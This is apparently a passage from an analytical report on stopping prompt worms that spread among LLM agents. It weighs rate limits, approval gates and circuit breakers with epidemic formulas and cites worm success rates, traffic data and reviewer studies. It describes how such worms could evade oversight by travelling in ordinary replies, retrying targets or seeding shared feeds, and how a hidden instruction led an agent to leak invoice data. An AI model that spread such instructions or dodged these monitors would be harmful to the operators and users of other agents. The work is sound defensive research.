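At 5% cleanup, cutting contacts from five to one triples the time to the midpoint but barely changes how many agents end up infected. The worm would eventually infect 90% of the 40,000 agents, but the limit might look like a success at first because fewer than 200 would be infected after 12 cycles. Once the worm had spread that widely, a cleaned agent would stay clean for little more than two cycles on average before being reinfected, and would then stay infected for about 20.

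To stop the worm at 5% cleanup, contacts would have to fall to about 0.08 per cycle, or one new agent every 12 cycles. At 50% cleanup, about 1.6 contacts per cycle would be low enough.

The threshold also gives the cleanup rate needed for a given amount of contact. With five contacts per cycle, operators would have to clean 76% of infected agents in every cycle, compared with 56% for two contacts and 39% for one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleanup alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, which holds for five contacts at every cleanup rate they tried. But their claim that only controls on persistence are reliable is too strong, because their curves show the worm dying out with one contact per cycle and 50% cleanup.

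Two details of the projection affect how to read these numbers. First, Zhang and colleagues do not say how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasts an hour, even a 5% cleanup rate means cleaning about 71% of infected agents every day. Second, under the formulas, operators can clean an agent in the same cycle in which it caught the worm. If cleanup reached only agents infected in earlier cycles, the limit at 50% cleanup would be about 0.8 contacts instead of 1.6.

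### What a delay is worth

A delay can still decide the outcome if operators use it to speed up cleanup. Suppose they notice the worm after eight cycles and raise cleanup from 5% to 50%. With five contacts per cycle, about 23,000 agents would already be infected, and the number would settle at about 20,500. With one contact per cycle, about 33 would be infected, and the worm would die out roughly 17 cycles later, as long as the limit stayed in place.

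In *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, Jamil and Chen judge limits on computer worms in the same way. They ask how much a limit slows an outbreak between the worm's release and the arrival of antivirus updates and software patches. In their equations no machine recovers during that time, because a rate limit does not remove the worm from infected machines.

The delay is also shorter if the worm starts in many agents at once. With one contact per cycle and 5% cleanup, starting from 100 infected agents instead of one would move the midpoint from 24 cycles to about 13. That could happen if many agents read the same infected source. Wang and Saxena found that 14 of the 15 trading designs they reviewed read news, so one false story in a widely used feed could reach nearly all of them at once. A limit on messages between agents would not prevent these initial infections.

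The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* give some evidence that less contact often delays infection rather than preventing it. In 11 of the 12 larger runs, assistants whose documents had more readers caught the worm earlier, mainly because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns. But among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the better-connected and 92% of the less connected eventually caught it. Nobody cleaned infected assistants in these runs, so the projection would also predict only a delay.

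### How many messages reviewers would have to stop

An approval gate leaves the worm's attempts unchanged but lowers the number that get through. If reviewers stop a share f of infected messages, the contact rate falls from k to k × (1 − f). The worm dies out if

f > 1 − γ / ((1 − γ) × k × p)

With five contacts per cycle and a 63% success rate, reviewers would have to stop about 98% of infected messages to prevent an outbreak at 5% cleanup, and about 68% at 50% cleanup. Participants in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better against a worm, the share of agents infected would still eventually reach 96% at 5% cleanup.

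These figures assume that a refusal only blocks one message. If the reviewer also reports the agent, operators can clean it sooner. At a 13.6% refusal rate, an infected agent that sends five separate messages in a cycle has a 52% chance of at least one refusal. If every refusal led to cleanup by the end of the cycle, an infected agent would infect others for about two cycles on average instead of 19. The reproduction number, which is 60 without any review, would fall to about 5. Blocking messages without reporting the agent would lower it only to 52.

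Reporting also reduces the share of messages that reviewers would have to stop, from 98% to about 67% at 5% cleanup. This is a best case, since it requires users to recognise that a refused message points to an infection, and operators to act on every report. It also requires the agent to message its five recipients separately. If it reached them all with one group post, reviewers would have only one chance to catch the worm.

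*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied ordinary errors that spread among cooperating agents and tested a defence that screens messages, then removes or rolls back unsafe claims. After testing the defence with parts taken out, the researchers concluded that screening without effective quarantine or rollback could use a lot of computing power and still leave the spread largely uncontrolled.

### How early a breaker would have to trip

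If a circuit breaker isolates an infected agent after m contacts, and the agent stays isolated until someone cleans it, the reproduction number is

R = m × p

At a success rate of 63%, an infected agent causes an average of 0.63 new infections if it contacts one other agent and 1.26 if it contacts two. To keep the average below one, the breaker has to trip before the second contact, at least if the worm sends its messages before ordinary cleanup finds the agent. An outbreak that starts with one agent would then infect fewer than three on average, including the first.

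At that threshold, a breaker that only counted recipients would halt nearly every working agent, so it would need another sign of infection, such as the same paragraph going to several recipients. Even a breaker that tripped after the first message could fail if that message was a group post. Two agents among the readers are enough to bring the reproduction number above one, and 30 would mean about 19 new infections.

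A slower breaker can still help, because isolating an agent has the same effect on spread as cleaning it. A breaker that isolates 30% of infected agents per cycle therefore raises the effective cleanup rate by nearly that much. With five contacts per cycle, breakers and operators together would have to isolate or clean 76% of infected agents per cycle to stop the outbreak. Limiting agents to one contact per cycle would lower this to 39%.

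A temporary halt works like a rate limit if nobody cleans the agent. An infected agent that is halted half the time makes about 2.5 contacts per cycle instead of five. At 5% cleanup, about 95% of agents would still become infected, with the midpoint at about 12 cycles.

### The three controls compared

| Control | What it would have to achieve at 5% cleanup | What it would have to achieve at 50% cleanup | Can it also speed up cleanup? |
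|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most about 0.08 contacts per cycle | At most about 1.6 contacts per cycle | Not by itself |
| Approval of every message | Stop about 98% of infected messages | Stop about 68% of infected messages | Yes, if reviewers report the agent and someone cleans it |
| Circuit breaker on the sender | Trip before the second contact | Trip before the second contact, unless cleanup comes first | Yes, if the halt leads someone to clean the agent |

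The last column matters most when ordinary cleanup is slow. A rate limit holds messages back without identifying which agents are infected, while approval and breakers can both single out an agent. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction for unsafe plans that spread between agents: resistance prevents an agent from adopting the plan, recovery returns an affected agent to safe behaviour, and isolation interrupts the chain from outside. A rate limit does none of these, but it gives them more time to work.

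### Repeated attempts on the same agent

The AgentWorm success rates are based on up to three attempts on each target, but only the first counts towards a limit on new recipients. The extra attempts raised the success rate for every language model. The last two columns give the number of contacts per cycle above which the worm persists at 50% cleanup, calculated from the models' success rates.

| Language model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Threshold with one attempt | Threshold with three attempts |
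|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Among agents that run on Minimax-M2.5, a limit of 1.5 new recipients per cycle would stop the worm if each recipient faced only one attempt, but not if each faced three. The limit doesn't restrict repeat attempts on the same recipient, and neither does an approval gate that checks only first contacts.

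Each further attempt probably adds less to a worm's chance of success. If each attempt on a Minimax agent had an independent 62% chance, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time, but the observed rate was 84%. The gap is larger for GLM-5, at 86% expected and 56% observed, so agents that refuse once seem more likely to refuse again. But Zhang and colleagues stopped after three attempts, and a worm in a startup file could keep trying the same few recipients for weeks.

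Counting every message would close this gap, but it would not make a loose limit strict enough. With 5% cleanup and the average first-attempt success rate of 46%, the worm would need only about 0.11 contacts per cycle to persist, compared with 0.08 if it can retry.

### When only some agents have the control

Jamil and Chen studied how Internet worms spread when only some machines are protected by a throttle. The throttle sharply slows outgoing worm traffic from protected machines, while unprotected machines send at full speed. Machines in both groups can catch the worm. If the throttle cuts outgoing infections to nearly zero, only unprotected machines spread the worm, so its early growth rate is proportional to their share of all machines. By this reasoning, protecting half of the machines doubles the time an outbreak takes to reach a given early size, and protecting 90% multiplies it by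 ten.

A linear fall in an outbreak's growth rate produces an exponential fall in the number infected by a given time, so two findings that seem to disagree can both be true. According to Jamil and Chen's summary, Wong and colleagues had found that the slowdown was linear in the number of machines or access routers with a limit. Jamil and Chen found that protecting more machines slowed an outbreak exponentially.

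Partial coverage is more of a problem if the aim is to stop the worm than to delay it. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, the threshold applies to the average number of contacts per agent, assuming that agents contact each other at random. Suppose some agents are limited to one contact per cycle and the rest make five. At 50% cleanup, the limit would have to cover about 85% of agents to bring the average below the threshold of 1.6. At 5% cleanup, the limit would fail even if it covered every agent.

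A limit in the network can cover many machines at once. Wong and colleagues concluded that the Internet's core routers were the best place for one. Jamil and Chen object that this analysis assumed a star-shaped network, with every machine connected through a central hub, which does not resemble the Internet. A group of agents that communicate through a single messaging platform is closer to that assumption, and the platform could avoid the coverage problem by limiting every account.

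In Jamil and Chen's calculations, which used figures for the Slammer worm and ten equal subnetworks, limiting traffic in both directions also worked much better than limiting only outgoing traffic. Once both directions were nearly closed, little new infection entered a protected subnetwork, and its outbreak depended on the infections already inside. For agents, the equivalent would be a company that restricts messages both to and from other companies. However, recognising incoming worm traffic takes time, and Jamil and Chen assumed that the incoming limit began only when an uncontrolled worm would have reached 25% of all machines. Any subnetwork the worm had already entered could still become fully infected.

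Zou and colleagues proposed quarantining suspected machines for a limited time. As with temporary halts on agents, the long-term effect would depend on whether someone cleaned the machines before releasing them.

A forwarding limit that works on people's messages could fail on agents that follow instructions much more reliably. WhatsApp normally lets a user forward a message to at most five chats at once, and to only one if others have already forwarded it many times. If one in ten recipients of a rumour passed it on, forwarding it to five single-person chats would produce an average of 0.5 new forwarders, and the rumour would fade unless people forwarded it repeatedly. At AgentWorm's success rate, contact with five agents would produce an average of 3.15 new infections. The one-chat limit would reduce this to 0.63, but only if the chat contained a single agent and the sender forwarded the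 worm just once.

### Simulations and experiments with agents

No published experiment seems to have varied a rate limit, an approval gate or a circuit breaker while a prompt worm spread among agents. The closest study is *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026), which varied how many neighbours each agent could write to and followed a false claim through the network. Unlike a prompt worm, the claim carried no instruction to copy itself.

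In 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents and no language model, an outbreak meant that at least seven agents had adopted and passed on the claim. Exposure per link was first held constant, so agents with more neighbours had more contact overall. With one in three exposed agents adopting the claim, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised the reproduction number from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%.

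The threshold of one is therefore less sharp in a small network than the formula implies. Some outbreaks reached seven agents even below it, and most failed above it. Chance also matters in Zhang and colleagues' projection. If infections and cleanups happen at random times, the probability that a worm starting from one agent dies out early is the removal rate divided by the growth rate. At 5% cleanup, that is about 4% with five contacts per cycle, 10% with one, and 84% with one contact every ten cycles. So a tight limit can stop many worms that start from one agent, even when it can't guarantee that they die out. An attacker could respond by starting the worm in several places. With ten independent starts under the tightest of these limits, the chance that at least one took hold would be about 83%.

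Niu and colleagues also ran a version in which each sender had a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Adding neighbours then left the reproduction number unchanged. A rate limit works in roughly this way if it counts recipients rather than posts, because a longer contact list then does not allow any more sending. But the share of runs with an outbreak still varied with the number of neighbours, from 15.8% to 28.2% at a reproduction number of 1.2.

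They then tested six copies of the language model Grok 4.3 on 36 invented questions. One copy passed on a false answer labelled as 80% reliable, while each of the others had a correct private source with a reliability between 74% and 90%. On average, 0.67 immediate neighbours accepted the false answer when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five, which is a third of the exposed neighbours in every case. That share follows from the design, because two of the six private sources were less reliable than the false answer and the model always chose the more reliable one. The experiment therefore confirms that more contact spreads a claim to more agents, but it is weak evidence of how easily agents believe each other in practice.

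For 12 of the questions, Niu and colleagues let the false answer spread until it stopped. It took more steps on average when each agent had four neighbours instead of five, but the same share of the other five agents, a third, ended up accepting it. With two neighbours, only a fifth did. The agents then formed a ring, so an agent that rejected the false answer could block the only route to the next. Less contact can therefore stop a worm if it leaves resistant agents between the infected ones and the rest. Zhang and colleagues assume random mixing, so their formulas cannot capture this effect.

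Other studies cover only part of the problem. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs and can pass on infectious jailbreaks, which are attacks that override a model's safety rules and spread from agent to agent. In its equations, the infection grows and persists if the chance of infection in a chat is more than twice the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. The equations again weigh spread against recovery, but the number of chats per round is fixed. *Recursive Governance* includes circuit breakers in its simulation of 17 agents, but derives their states from the calculated spread of a failure, so it does not test whether breakers would have reduced the spread. Wu and colleagues tested whether agents could communicate and whether they would continue unsafe work, but did not run an outbreak experiment.

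*Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests that average contact can be a poor guide to how far a worm spreads. In its 36 smaller networks, assistants received an average of 1.2 to 4.6 documents from others, depending on the workload. The share infected did not rise steadily with the workload. It stayed between 61% and 73% across the four language models and was lowest in the busiest networks. Measures such as group size and the number of readers per document did not predict the spread across all models either. Contact may still matter, because the busiest networks were also the largest and ran the longest. But the spread seems to have depended heavily on which documents the worm reached first and who read them. A limit on average contact may not account for this, especially since a fifth of infected assistants caused most of the transmissions in the larger networks.

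### How much the results depend on the testbed

Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle, which they call conservative, and measured the 63% success rate on their own test network, so neither figure comes from agents in ordinary use. They expect real success rates to be lower because other messages in busy channels would compete with the worm for an agent's attention, people might notice the odd requests, and some platforms would shorten or filter the text.

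The threshold moves in proportion to the success rate:

| Success rate per contact | Contacts per cycle needed to persist, 5% cleanup | Contacts per cycle needed to persist, 50% cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| 63% (average) | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 100 |

With only 5% cleanup, a worm with a 1% success rate would die out even at five contacts per cycle. At a 10% success rate, a limit of one contact every two cycles would be just enough to stop it. As the success rate rises from 10% towards the AgentWorm average, a limit strict enough to stop the worm at that cleanup rate would soon make normal work difficult.

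Success rates would also differ between language models. If a company runs all of its agents on Minimax-M2.5 and they write mostly to each other, the first row applies, and a limit calculated from the average would be too high. At 50% cleanup, for instance, a limit of 1.5 contacts per cycle would stop the worm in a well-mixed population but not within that company.

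## Can a worm spread at normal message volume?

Rate limits and circuit breakers depend on an infected agent sending more messages, or writing to more recipients, than a healthy one. If a prompt worm can spread without changing an agent's traffic, a limit loose enough for normal work won't slow it, and a breaker that monitors volume won't trip.

Two tests suggest that a worm could spread at normal message volume. AgentWorm attached itself to replies that the agent would have sent anyway, and each agent passed Microsoft's relay message to only one other. But neither test shows that traffic stayed normal. In the AgentWorm trials, the infected agent sent follow-up messages when a target hesitated. On the direct-message route, it also asked the target to paste back its altered file and compared the text word by word. Such conversations would probably be longer than usual, and Zhang and colleagues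 do not report comparing the message counts of infected and clean agents.

A worm can multiply only if each infected agent passes it to several others, either through extra messages or through many ordinary replies.

If a worm relies on ordinary replies, its speed depends on how many different agents an infected agent normally writes to. At AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, an agent that writes to one new agent a week would cause a new infection about every 11 days, which gives operators time to find the worm. An agent that writes to 50 new agents a day would cause about 31 infections a day without sending any extra messages.

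### Setting a threshold

To detect abnormal traffic, an operator needs a baseline, which is the level of traffic to expect without a worm, and a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software more likely to miss a worm or detect it late.

Suppose 10,000 agents each send an average of 20 messages a day at random times. One worm doubles an infected agent's average to 40, while another raises it only to 22. The table compares the effects of two thresholds.

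| Alarm if an agent sends | False alarms a day, with no worm | Daily chance of detecting an agent that averages 40 | Daily chance of detecting an agent that averages 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 messages a day | 135 | 94% | 4% |
| More than 40 messages a day | One every four days | 46% | 0.02% |

The higher threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but takes about two days on average to detect the faster worm in an infected agent. Neither threshold works well against the slower worm. Even the lower one would take about 25 days to flag an infected agent, and most of its alarms would be false unless the worm had already infected a large share of the network.

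A rise too small to notice in one agent's traffic may be obvious in the total. If the slower worm infected 1,000 of the 10,000 agents, daily traffic would rise from 200,000 messages to 202,000. If agents' traffic varies independently, the daily total normally has a standard deviation of only about 450 messages, so the extra 2,000 would stand out. But by then, an outbreak that started with one agent would have doubled about ten times. The total would not rise at all if the worm travelled only in replies that agents were sending anyway.

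The calculation depends on the agents' message counts varying independently. If something that affects them all, such as a holiday, makes the total fluctuate by 5%, the normal variation is 10,000 messages. Even if the slower worm infected every agent, it would then raise the total by only twice that.

### What normal agent traffic looks like

Activity on Moltbook is far less even than in this example. *Interaction Theater* (2026) covers 22,651 agents that wrote 3.53 million comments, an average of 156 each, but the median agent had commented on only four posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that most of the 34,905 agents that posted wrote fewer than ten posts, while the most prolific wrote thousands. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for activity, where zero means all agents are equally active and a value near one means a few agents account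 for almost all activity.

A single threshold for all agents would either flag the busiest ones constantly or be too high to detect a change in the rest. Operators could base each agent's threshold on its own history, but an agent with four comments has too little history for that. The busiest agents are also the ones through which a worm could spread fastest at normal volume.

Moltbook's total traffic is also unstable. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February 2026, then fell below 10,000 a day about a week later, while new posts rose to 148,897 a day. *Form Without Function* traces both shifts to changes in the platform's instructions to agents. An alarm on total traffic would probably have gone off both times without any worm. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains hourly totals for 78 days, which researchers could use to estimate how often such false alarms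 would occur.

Workplace data mostly counts requests, which are individual calls to a language model, rather than messages between agents, but it can still show how unevenly agents work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests from two weeks on a platform whose agents did coding, data analysis and office work. The median session made two requests, while the busiest 1% of sessions each made at least 250. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level.

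Scheduled jobs cause some legitimate bursts. On this platform, 35.8% of tasks started automatically. Of the recurring automated tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically repeated every 30 minutes or less. If an agent emails a report to 40 people every Monday at nine, the burst looks abnormal compared with the agent's daily average but normal compared with the same hour last week. A new job has no previous week to compare with, so its first run could still set off a false alarm.

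Another reason is that orchestrators, which divide a job among other agents and collect their results, have to write to many recipients. In the widest 1% of the platform's sessions, the workflow had at least 17 tasks side by side. An orchestrator that gave 17 such tasks to 17 new agents within ten minutes would trip the breaker in the earlier 60-agent example when it messaged the sixth agent.

Parallel branches in a workflow do not always run at the same time. When one request led to several others, only 0.225% of the pairs overlapped, and 83.9% started more than ten seconds apart. If messages follow the same pattern, a breaker that counts recipients over a few seconds would halt fewer orchestrators than one that counts over ten minutes, but would also miss slower worms.

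Even a single agent working for one person alternates between silence and activity. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 sessions of a coding agent over 24 hours. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Compared with the average over the whole session, each normal burst would look about five times too busy.

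### A sequential test for scanning worms

*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) describes a test that works at any speed because it measures how often a machine's new contacts fail, rather than their volume. A scanning worm tries one address after another, and most of them don't respond. Uninfected machines mostly contact addresses that are likely to answer.

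The test is sequential, which means that it updates its conclusion after each observation instead of waiting for a fixed number. It considers only first contacts, which are connection requests to machines that the sender has not contacted before. Schechter and colleagues assumed that 70% of a healthy machine's first contacts succeed, compared with 10% of an infected machine's. They set a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per test and a detection rate of 99%. The test then follows these steps:

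1. Each machine starts with a score of 1.
2. If a first contact succeeds, the software multiplies the score by 0.1/0.7, which is the same as dividing it by seven. A success is seven times as likely from a healthy machine.
3. If the contact fails or does not answer within three seconds, the software multiplies the score by 0.9/0.3, or three.
4. If the score falls below 1, the software resets it to 1.
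5. If the score reaches 0.99/0.00005 = 19,800, the software reports an infection.

Apart from the reset, the score is a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the observed outcomes are from an infected machine than from a healthy one. In the following example, a worm infects the machine after its third contact.

| First contacts | Outcome | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | 1 (after a reset from 0.14) |
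| 2 | Fails | 3 |
| 3 | Succeeds | 1 (after a reset from 0.43) |
| 4 to 6 | All fail | 27 |
| 7 | Succeeds | 3.9 |
| 8 to 15 | All fail | About 25,300, so the alarm goes off |

The alarm goes off after the worm has made 12 contacts. Without the lucky success, the alarm would have gone off after ten, because nine failures in a row give a score of 19,683, just below the threshold. The reset stops a long record of good behaviour from hiding a new infection.

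#### Adding a credit-based limit

The test may have to wait three seconds to count a failure, and a fast worm can contact thousands of machines in that time. Schechter and colleagues therefore added a rate limit that starts each machine with ten credits. Each first contact uses one credit and returns two if it succeeds. A machine with no credits cannot make new contacts, but it receives one credit after four seconds at zero. Balances above ten shrink by up to a third every second, so a worm cannot use a large balance that the machine built up earlier.

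If a share θ of first contacts succeeds, each contact changes the balance by 2θ − 1 on average. At a success rate of 70%, a machine gains 0.4 credits per contact and can keep making new contacts quickly. At 10%, it loses 0.8 credits per contact, so the initial balance lasts for about 12 contacts. The virus throttle gives every machine the same allowance, regardless of its success rate.

#### Results on recorded traffic

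Schechter and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings from an internet provider, one from April 2003 with 404 active machines and one from January 2004 with 451.

| Result, both recordings combined | Sequential test with credits | Virus throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines detected, out of 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms caused by file-sharing programs | 17 | 5 |
| Other false alarms | 6 | 0 |
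| Healthy machines slowed unnecessarily | 0 | 143 |
| First contacts allowed by two fast worm infections | 10 and 10 | 6 and 7 |
| First contacts allowed by two other scanners | 10 and 10 | 102 and 526 |

The throttle stopped the fast worm slightly sooner, but the sequential test detected slow scanning far better. The total of 12 infections seems to include only those that at least one method flagged, so both may have missed others. Three of the six other false alarms came from web traffic, apparently because a network outage made many contacts fail at once. The test treats each outcome as independent, so several failures with a shared cause can look like strong evidence of infection.

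### Applying the test to agents

Failed contacts are a poor sign of a prompt worm. An agent usually finds recipients in a directory, a contact list or a conversation, so nearly all of its messages arrive. Schechter and colleagues warn that their test would probably miss computer worms that pick targets from a machine's past contacts. A prompt worm can spread in much the same way.

Unanswered messages are not a good substitute either, because silence is normal on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* reports that 91.4% of post authors there never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. A worm might even get more answers than an ordinary message, since some targets in the AgentWorm trials confirmed that they had followed the instructions.

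The same method could use any yes-or-no sign that is more common in infected agents, such as whether an outgoing message repeats a passage the agent recently received. Suppose that 5% of healthy messages and all of the worm's messages do this. Each of 1,000 agents sends 20 messages a day, every one to a different agent. A breaker halts an agent after a set number of repeating messages in a row and holds the last one. The table uses AgentWorm's 63% success rate, and the other figures are invented.

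| Repeating messages in a row before a halt | Worm messages that get through | Reproduction number | False halts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | About 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.26 | About 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.89 | One every eight days |

Halting an agent at the second message would contain the worm but cause about 50 false halts a day. Waiting for the third message would remove 95% of the false halts but let the outbreak grow. Waiting for ten contacts, as in the test on computer worms, would give a reproduction number of 6.3. A detector of prompt worms therefore needs much stronger evidence from each message than a failed connection provides.

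Actual results would probably be worse than the table suggests. Healthy agents may send the same notice to a whole team, producing runs of repeated messages, and email replies often quote the original. A worm's wording can also change with each copy, as it did in the AgentWorm trials.

### Signals other than volume

The share of messages that go to new recipients can reveal a worm even when the total stays the same. If an agent sends 20 messages a day and the number going to new recipients rises from the normal one to five, the share rises from 5% to 25%. The table compares this signal with three others.

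| Signal | What a worm might change | Normal traffic that looks similar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new recipients | An agent suddenly writes to many strangers | A new project or a new group of customers | Shows nothing if the worm spreads through existing conversations |
| Simultaneous rises | Many agents become more active in the same period | Scheduled jobs and changed instructions | Appears only after many agents are infected |
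| Loops | A message returns to an agent that already sent it | Long exchanges between the same agents | Rare at the start of an outbreak in a large network |
| Repeated text | Different agents send the same passage | Templates, quoted emails and popular links | Weaker if agents reword the text |

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records an episode of simultaneous activity on Moltbook when at least a set number of different agents act on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. In 30 days of data, 98.33% of these episodes lasted less than a day. The paper notes that such coordination is not necessarily malicious. Agents also react quickly to ordinary posts. *The Moltbook Files* reports a median of 34.2 seconds before the first comment.

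The rule detects many agents converging on one target, but a worm spreads from one agent to many, so the software would have to look for many agents that start sending similar text. The hourly word counts in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* could help researchers test this, because a phrase might spread while total traffic stayed flat. A shared link would be weaker evidence, because addresses often recur. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* includes 2,386 sessions of an agent similar to OpenClaw, in which 64% of web page fetches went to addresses that came up more than once.

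Checking for loops is most useful in small groups. Microsoft's relay message returned to its first agent after six hops because only six agents were involved. If 100 of 40,000 agents are infected and the worm picks targets at random, only one in 400 of its messages reaches an agent that is already infected. Some agent software already checks for loops within a session, but a loop across several owners' agents may be visible only to the platform. Microsoft Research similarly warns that an attack's source can be hard to trace from any single agent.

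Repeated activity is also common without a worm. *Interaction Theater* reports that when an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once in 19.7% of cases, and one agent left 1,002 comments on a single post. A loop detector would do better to check whether the same instructions have returned than to count exchanges between the same agents.

Other detectors combine the content of messages with the pattern of who writes to whom. *INFA-Guard* (2026) presents a detector that sorts agents into clean, infected and attacking, based on how their messages change from turn to turn and each agent's position in the network. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) scores how far each agent's messages depart from the theme of the conversation, since what counts as normal depends on the task. Such methods could detect a worm in ordinary replies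 even if message volume doesn't rise, although a few lines added to a useful answer might not move the answer far from the theme.

*SAIGuard* (2026) compares its own detector with six others, including one that looks for agents whose messages fit poorly with those of their neighbours. This method should work best early in an outbreak, when most of an infected agent's neighbours are still clean. It could become less reliable as the worm spreads, because infected agents' messages would start to resemble one another.

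## What the controls cost in delay and lost work

Operators are more likely to switch off a control if it interferes with their agents' work. Rate limits delay messages, approval gates take up people's time, and circuit breakers sometimes stop agents that have done nothing wrong. To compare these costs, suppose a single agent sends 100 messages a day. Twelve of them go to new recipients, and all 12 are ready to send at 9:00, when the agent asks other agents for figures for a report.

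### Delay from rate limits

Suppose a throttle lets an agent write to one new recipient every five minutes and doesn't delay messages to recent contacts. If the agent has requests for 12 new recipients ready at 9:00, the first leaves immediately and the last at 9:55, so the average wait is 27.5 minutes. If the throttle lists only five recent contacts, as the virus throttle did, most of the 12 will count as new again the next morning. A longer list would avoid this, but it would also let a worm reach more recipients without delay.

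Letting the agent save up unused allowance shortens the wait. If it can send five requests at once, the last one leaves at 9:35 and the average wait falls to just under 12 minutes. But an infected agent could also write to five new agents at once. At AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, about three of them would be infected before the limit had any effect.

Steady traffic can also build up a queue. If messages to new recipients arrive at random times, the throttle releases one every s minutes, and the agent uses a share u of its limit, standard queueing theory gives

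average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

If a throttle releases one message every five minutes, messages from an agent that uses half of its limit wait 2.5 minutes on average, and those from an agent that uses 90% wait 22.5 minutes. If demand exceeds the limit, the queue keeps growing until demand falls. A throttle restricts a worm most when its limit is just above normal use, but small increases in legitimate work also cause the longest delays at that setting.

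A limit strict enough to stop a very infectious worm would cause much longer delays. If an interaction cycle lasts an hour, the earlier limit of 1.6 contacts per cycle, which stops AgentWorm at 50% cleanup, would delay the twelfth request by almost seven hours. The limit of 0.08 contacts per cycle needed at 5% cleanup would delay it by nearly six days.

#### How delays add up along a chain

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how agents' delays combine. The delays add up when agents work in sequence. When agents work in parallel, the next step waits for the slowest agent. When two agents go back and forth, each round adds both agents' delays.

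Suppose each of the 12 agents has to ask four new specialists, and each specialist has to ask three new data agents. Every agent has the same five-minute throttle, and the table excludes the time agents spend working.

| Step | New recipients per agent | Longest wait at this step | Last message leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example agent asks the team agents | 12 | 55 minutes | 9:55 |
| The team agents ask the specialists | 4 | 15 minutes | 10:10 |
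| The specialists ask the data agents | 3 | 10 minutes | 10:20 |

The report needs every answer, so it is 80 minutes late, even though the average wait at the first step was under half an hour. The answers come back without delay because they go to recent contacts. A cap on all messages could delay the answers too, and would slow any pair of agents revising a draft together.

Delay causes lost work when a task exceeds a time limit. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents with faulty connections to their tools, and counted a task as failed if it was still running after 50 minutes. Under that rule, the example agent would fail its task before the twelfth request was sent. The faults affected tools rather than messages between agents, and nobody seems to have measured how many tasks agents complete when those messages are capped.

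### Minutes spent on approval

The daily labour for one agent is

minutes per day = messages × share held for approval × seconds per review / 60

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how long reviews take. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

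Each volunteer saw one of four designs. The last column of the table applies the median decision time to the example agent's 100 messages.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision | Minutes a day for 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 39 |
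| The details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 64 |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 55 |

Reviewers with the last design took twice as long as those with the first but approved fewer than half as many harmful requests. The difference in harmful approvals between the last two designs could be due to chance. The daily totals probably understate the labour, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median and because each interruption also disrupts the reviewer's other work.

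With the last design, volunteers refused 76% of harmful requests. That would be enough to stop AgentWorm at five contacts per cycle and 50% cleanup, which required a 68% refusal rate in the earlier calculation. But people probably won't do as well in ordinary work. The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, and half were harmful, whereas a worm's messages would arrive among many harmless ones. In Anthropic's study, where the dangerous command was one request among many, only 13.6% of participants refused it.

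#### Harmless messages that reviewers refuse

At the refusal rates in the table, the example agent would lose 8 to 14 legitimate messages a day. This estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that the catch rate is. At the 97% approval rate of Claude Code users, the agent would lose at most three a day.

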